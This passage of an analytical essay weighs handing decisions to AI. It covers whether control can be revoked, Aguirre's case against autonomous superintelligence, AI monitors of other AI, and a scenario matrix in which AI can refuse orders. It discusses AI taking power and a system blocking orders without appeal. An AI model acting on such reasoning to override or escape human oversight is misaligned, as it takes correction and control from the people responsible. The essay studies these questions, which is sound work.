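Even the permanent transfer produces a gain on average here, which helps explain why handing over control can seem sensible to people who are confident in the system. But at a 20% chance of failure, a permanent transfer would lose $100 billion on average, while one that people could end after two years would still gain $380 billion. The less people know about a system, the more they should value being able to dismiss it. These sums also leave out whatever people lose simply by not deciding for themselves.

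### When the off switch no longer helps

People can keep the legal right to take decisions back after they have lost the ability to use it, sometimes because events move too fast. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, cost the firm more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. The staff were entitled to stop it at any moment, but the firm was close to ruin by the time they understood the problem. Chin and colleagues count too little time to react as one of the ways people lose control.

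Taking decisions back from an AI can be dangerous if people have lost the expertise to make them. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off, leaving the crew with full authority over the aircraft. The plane could still fly, but the crew lost control of it and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that pilots had not been trained to handle such a plane manually at high altitude.

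The same could happen to a whole society. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose greatest fear is that within five, ten or twenty years nobody will still understand finance, politics or science. A parliament in that position could vote to stop using its AI systems, but its members would not know what would happen next or whom to appoint instead.

People can also come to depend on a system so heavily that ending its role would do more harm than tolerating its faults. Competition encourages this dependence. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who writes that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that the organisations which bet on AI have been the most successful. If a country's rivals prosper after letting AI run their economies, its government may never dare to use its right to revoke AI's authority, and the threat to do so will stop influencing anyone.

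OpenAI's proposed limits address part of this problem, since people have a better chance of judging a system that is only somewhat more capable than they are. AI could also help people supervise AI. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak wants to use it to monitor other AI systems and keep untrustworthy ones below a dangerous level of ability, though he thinks this will fail on the current path. But people who rely on AI monitors to judge when to revoke a transfer have handed over that judgment too, so they need a way to check the monitors.

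### Aguirre's case for not building it

The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks that conditions placed on handing decisions to AI would not hold. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that nobody should build AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, because people could not understand or predict it. He writes that "we will grant power to it, or it will take it." In his view, a race between companies or countries would therefore only determine whose superintelligence takes control first. Solving alignment would not remove this danger, he argues, because people would still have to manage systems that are faster and more capable than they are.

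Aguirre proposes that governments track the computing power that companies use for AI and put hard caps on it. Governments would also make developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems and require proof of safety before anyone built or used them. Companies could still make what he calls Tool AI, which has some of the three features but not all at a high level. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* explains that people would keep the important decisions. If a tool acted on its own, its makers would have to state the probability that it would exceed its limits and justify the figure.

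Aguirre accepts that waiting would delay cures for some diseases, but thinks the advantage of waiting is enormous. If AGI can be made safe, he argues, almost everyone will still benefit when it comes, whereas humanity could lose everything by rushing. He passes too quickly over the people who would miss out. About 60 million people die each year, and a ten-year delay would mean the deaths of people whom an earlier cure would have saved. The case for waiting depends on how large the danger is and on how much Tool AI can do in the meantime.

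Caps on computing power would also become less effective as developers learned to do more with less of it. The caps would need the cooperation of governments that now see AI as a race. Aguirre's argument is more persuasive about how to make the decision than about how to enforce it. He accepts that humanity might one day choose to build "wise and powerful benefactors", but only once it understands how to do so safely, and only if humanity as a whole deliberately decides to.

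### Who can say no?

A November 2023 essay describes four scenarios that depend on whether people can see how AI affects their lives and make choices about it, and on whether AI can recognise and refuse illegal or unethical orders. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, published the essay in a collection about AI's effects by 2040.

| | AI can refuse orders | AI cannot refuse orders |
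|---|---|---|
| **People can see and choose** | Careful Choices | AI as Infrastructure |
| **People cannot see or choose** | Angel on the King's Shoulder | And Then It Got Worse |

The essay treats "Careful Choices" as the healthiest outcome. In "AI as Infrastructure", AI resembles a corporation, important but largely subject to human choices and prejudices. "Angel on the King's Shoulder" is a benevolent dictatorship in which AI restrains the people in charge while the public has little say. The essay suggests this might arise if desperate leaders were struggling with the climate. "And Then It Got Worse", in which neither people nor AI can refuse, seemed depressingly close to conditions in the 2020s.

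The idea that AI should be able to refuse comes from American military training, which teaches soldiers to recognise and reject illegal orders. According to the essay, developers probably wouldn't build this ability without legal pressure, and it would take some awful event to create that pressure. The clearest refusal since then has come from a company, Anthropic, which Amodei says risked its future by refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons, despite the threat of legal sanctions.

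Letting AI refuse orders transfers less power than letting it govern. A system can refuse to bomb a hospital without deciding who should run the country. But a system that can block any order without appeal has a great deal of control, especially if the state can't function without it. Refusing illegal orders is easier to justify than refusing on ethical grounds, because courts can review a legal refusal against published law, while an ethical one depends on values that a developer chose. Both scenarios in which AI can refuse leave open who decides what it refuses, and in Angel on the King's Shoulder the public could not find out.

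### Deciding for people who are not yet born

In 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that about half the adults alive at any time would be dead within nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period. Madison replied that the dead also leave improvements behind, so it can be fair for those who benefit from them to share the debts. He also thought that governments that kept expiring would be weak.

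Most countries have followed Madison, and some go further. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity or the principle of democracy. This rule binds later generations to keep them able to govern themselves. An irreversible handover to AI would take that ability away, even if every living person had voted for it. If their grandchildren were content, that would be weak evidence that the choice had been right, since the grandchildren might have learned their values from the AI.

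Refusing to hand decisions to AI also affects people who had no say. Burnham's principle is meant to hold "always", and a treaty that enforced it could deny later generations a better decision-maker than any they could find among themselves. They could repeal the treaty, which is an important difference. But repeal would come too late for people who had died of a disease that AI would have cured or in a war that it would have prevented, and they would not have agreed to wait either.
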